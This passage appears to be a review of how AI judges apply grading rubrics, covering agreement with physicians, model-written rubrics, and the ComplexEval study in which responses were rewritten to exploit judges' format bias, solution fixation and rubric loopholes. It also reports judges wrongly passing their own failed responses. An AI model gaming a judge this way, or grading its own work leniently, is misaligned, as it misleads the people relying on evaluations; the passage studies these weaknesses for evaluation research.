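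Criteria that lack the answer can be hard to spot because they look reasonable. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, give the example of "Totals are correct" for a task with 30 invoices. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and had a model rewrite half the criteria in each so that they still called for a factual check but left out what a judge would need to do it, such as the expected values. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to pick the fault from a list of eight or say there was none. It didn't identify the missing information in any of the 60 rubrics. It may have noticed that something was wrong and chosen the wrong label, but it also recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

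Patel and colleagues tried their rubrics on several judges and rewrote criteria for which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence. This should catch vague wording, but a judge that is confident in a false belief won't report low confidence. A person can instead check whether somebody who knew nothing about the subject could apply each criterion.

### How closely judges agree with experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of expert-written rubrics for individual questions. It grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 physician-written criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, as HealthBench's judge, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 against the physicians, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written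 medical summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707.

These figures cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. Those criteria are the most likely to contain a specific fact, and the HealthBench check doesn't measure how well a judge applies them.

Experts also disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians applied 911 identically worded criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them (kappa 0.51). On 52 cases that overlap with the original HealthBench check, AI judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 for agreement with one another. A judge can therefore agree with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other, even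 though many individual verdicts remain open to dispute.

Broad criteria can also lead different judges to make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested several judges on essays that people had scored for traits such as grammar and vocabulary. For every judge, at least 96.9% of the scores that differed from the human score were lower.

A precise criterion doesn't guarantee a fair verdict either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on instruction-following and coding tasks where a program can check every criterion. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when they had written the response themselves. Some of this effect may reflect general weakness on tasks the judge can't do rather than self-preference, as Roytburg and colleagues found for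 pairwise comparison. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

### Rubrics written by models

Rubrics take experts a long time to write. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours, including the reference answer, rubric and review. Developers therefore often have a model write the rubric, sometimes the same model that will apply it.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a recorded human preference. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the responses. AI judges then picked the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the annotators' rubric. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

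| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The gap also isn't due only to missing knowledge, because the human criteria describe what users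 want as well as facts.

One of their examples shows how a model's mistaken belief gets into the rubric it writes. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric is based on the assumption that the question already has a numerical answer. It checks the calculation, so it passes a response that assumes 3% and fails one that asks for the rate.

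The usual way of generating rubrics makes this likely. In the method that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as its baseline, the judge reads the task, uses its existing beliefs to sketch what a strong answer needs to cover, and turns the sketch into four to seven criteria. If the judge believes Benjamin's books cost $295, it may write "states that the total is $295" and then reject the correct $280, just as it would with a self-generated reference. If it writes "adds the subtotals correctly" instead, it will still use the same false belief when it grades.

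A second judge that has the correct total, $280, could grade correctly using the criterion "adds the subtotals correctly", but following "states that the total is $295" would lead it to the wrong verdict. A criterion that contains the answer can therefore pass a false belief from the model that wrote the rubric to every judge that uses it.

It also makes the belief easier to find. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, prompts the model to put specific values in the criteria, such as T-Mobile's price-to-earnings ratio of 22.2 for 2024. A person can check that number against the company's accounts, whereas a criterion like "the valuation is accurate" gives them nothing to check until the judge applies it. So, as with reference answers, an expert could correct a model's draft instead of writing the criteria from scratch.

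Having a different model write the rubric gives limited protection against the judge's mistaken beliefs, because the two models may share them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested judges from four laboratories on PopQA. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were grading answers, not writing rubrics, so this is only indirect evidence, but a model that doubts a correct answer is unlikely to make it a rubric requirement.

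### What the rubric leaves out

A rubric can also fail because none of its criteria cover a relevant fact. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch to investors for an education company in China. According to the introduction, the company planned to sell tutoring to schoolchildren, a business that the country's "Double Reduction" policy had banned in 2021. With a general checklist, the judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but none of them mentioned the ban.

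Song and colleagues then had each judge write down its knowledge of the subject and its own likely biases, and use these notes to write a new rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, with the explanation that the pitch ignored the policy. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7 for similar reasons, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave 9.9.

In the appendix to the same paper, Claude and GPT-5.1 both describe the company as a provider of vocational education and criticize the pitch for not explaining how the policy affects the company. They also mark the pitch down for financial figures that don't add up. Gemini, in contrast, praises the pitch for turning policy constraints into an advantage. The case therefore isn't good evidence that several judges endorsed an illegal business.

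It is better evidence of unused knowledge, because Claude and GPT-5.1 knew about the policy but raised it only after the extra step. A shared false belief wouldn't explain that. If an expert had added a criterion such as "explains how the company complies with the 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren", the judges wouldn't have needed to remember the policy.

Agreement between judges wouldn't have revealed the omission. Song and colleagues found that judges' scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25 when each wrote its own rubric. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised the correlation to 0.54 for one set of responses and 0.70 for another, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under those headings. Judges that share a rubric may therefore agree because they assess the same things, even if they all miss something else. The study had no human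 grades, so it can't show which scores were right.

Rubrics can leave out priorities as well as facts. If a rubric doesn't specify whether safety matters more than brevity, for example, the judge has to use its own priorities. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a case where one response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. Stating the weights in the rubric solves this problem, but the weights need checking too. Aich and colleagues had five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, rate how essential each criterion was. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have higher weights.

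### Answers altered to exploit the rubric

Both references and rubrics can cause a judge to make new kinds of errors. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called ComplexEval to measure them. Its basic part has 1,056 samples from 12 kinds of task, such as coding and translation. Each sample contains a better and a worse response. Models wrote the references and rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to preserve the worse response's meaning, then rewrote that response to exploit either the reference or the rubric.

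Six judges scored the responses with and without this help. A judge was counted as correct on a comparison if it scored the better response more than half a point higher. The table gives each judge's accuracy without help, in percent, and the change in percentage points with the reference or rubric. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models.

| Judge | Unaltered, no help | Adding reference | Adding rubric | Altered to exploit reference, no help | Adding reference | Altered to exploit rubric, no help | Adding rubric |
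|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | +2.67 | −0.25 | 60.94 | −0.47 | 65.01 | −0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | +4.74 | +0.54 | 59.72 | −1.66 | 67.20 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | +3.12 | +3.28 | 56.72 | −0.19 | 63.64 | −0.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62 | +4.00 | +1.68 | 62.10 | −1.15 | 68.67 | −2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32 | +0.57 | +0.40 | 64.31 | −4.50 | 71.47 | −2.21 |
| o4-mini | 73.58 | +2.75 | +0.57 | 64.90 | −1.00 | 71.25 | −0.14 |

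References helped every judge on unaltered samples and hurt every judge on altered ones, though the smallest losses were only one or two samples. For five of the six judges, the gain was larger than the loss. Rubrics helped less, and their gains exceeded their losses only for GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. This fits the poor quality of model-written rubrics in RubricBench.

Most of the drop in accuracy on the reference-altered samples occurred before the judges saw a reference. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy without help fell from 69.24% to 59.72%, and adding the reference lowered it by only another 1.66 points. Across the six judges, the rewriting alone lowered accuracy by 6.2 to 10.8 points. The rewritten responses may have been more persuasive to any reader, or may have gained some of the reference's good content.

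The advanced part of ComplexEval has 400 harder samples from olympiad maths, creative writing and role-play, with references and rubrics written by people. DeepSeek-R1 altered the responses to trigger five specific biases:

- Format bias means favouring a response that looks like the reference, for example because it uses the same mathematical phrases.
- Solution fixation means favouring the reference's approach and penalizing valid alternatives.
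- Stereotype amplification occurs when background information, such as a character's profile, leads the judge to reward behaviour that fits a stereotype but contradicts the context.
- Criteria loophole bias means overlooking faults that the rubric doesn't mention.
- Criteria entanglement means giving similar scores on every criterion, so that a strength in one hides a weakness in another.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which altering a piece of creative writing raised its score by at least half a point. The "unaltered" column gives the baseline rate without alterations. The paper gives no results for o4-mini in this part.

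| Judge | Unaltered | Format | Solution | Loophole | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 12 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 19 | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 15 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | 19 | 28 | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 22 | 53 | 18 | 34 |

Only stereotype amplification bears directly on belief dependence, because the judge rewards something that fits what it already believes about a kind of person. Li and colleagues tested it only in role-play, where the effect was weak: the alterations succeeded 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the baseline.

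Format bias and solution fixation are closer to the opposite problem, since the judge relies too much on the reference. A judge with a loophole bias uses too little of its own knowledge, as Claude and GPT-5.1 may have done with the education pitch. Making a judge depend less on its own beliefs could make all three worse.

Entanglement matters indirectly, because a judge that wrongly believes a calculation is correct may also give higher scores on other criteria, including those that contain the answer. Grading each criterion in a separate call should limit this, as Rubricon and *Does the Citation Matter?* do. But separate calls can create new errors. When Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults, the judges found no more than about 15 when grading everything together. Grading one aspect at a time removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults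 even in dialogues that had none.

### Are reasoning models more vulnerable?

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to these biases. They compare three pairs of related models: Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini. On altered samples, the reasoning model in each pair lost more accuracy than its counterpart when given the reference or rubric. DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 3.4 points across the two conditions, compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.

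The pattern holds within pairs, but it isn't a general rule. o4-mini lost less than DeepSeek-V3 with both references and rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini may also differ in ways other than their training to reason. In olympiad maths, the alterations that exploited format succeeded 55% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 27% against QwQ-32B and 32% against DeepSeek-R1.

The result also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues measure the loss from adding a reference to an altered sample. If we instead keep the reference in the prompt and compare unaltered with altered samples, accuracy falls by 15.9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.1 for DeepSeek-R1, and by 14.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 12.4 for o4-mini. The reasoning model falls further only in the Qwen pair, by 11.7 points compared with 9.3.

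With the reference or rubric in the prompt, each reasoning model was more accurate on altered samples than its partner, even where its loss was larger. Of the six models, o4-mini was the most accurate on both altered and unaltered samples.
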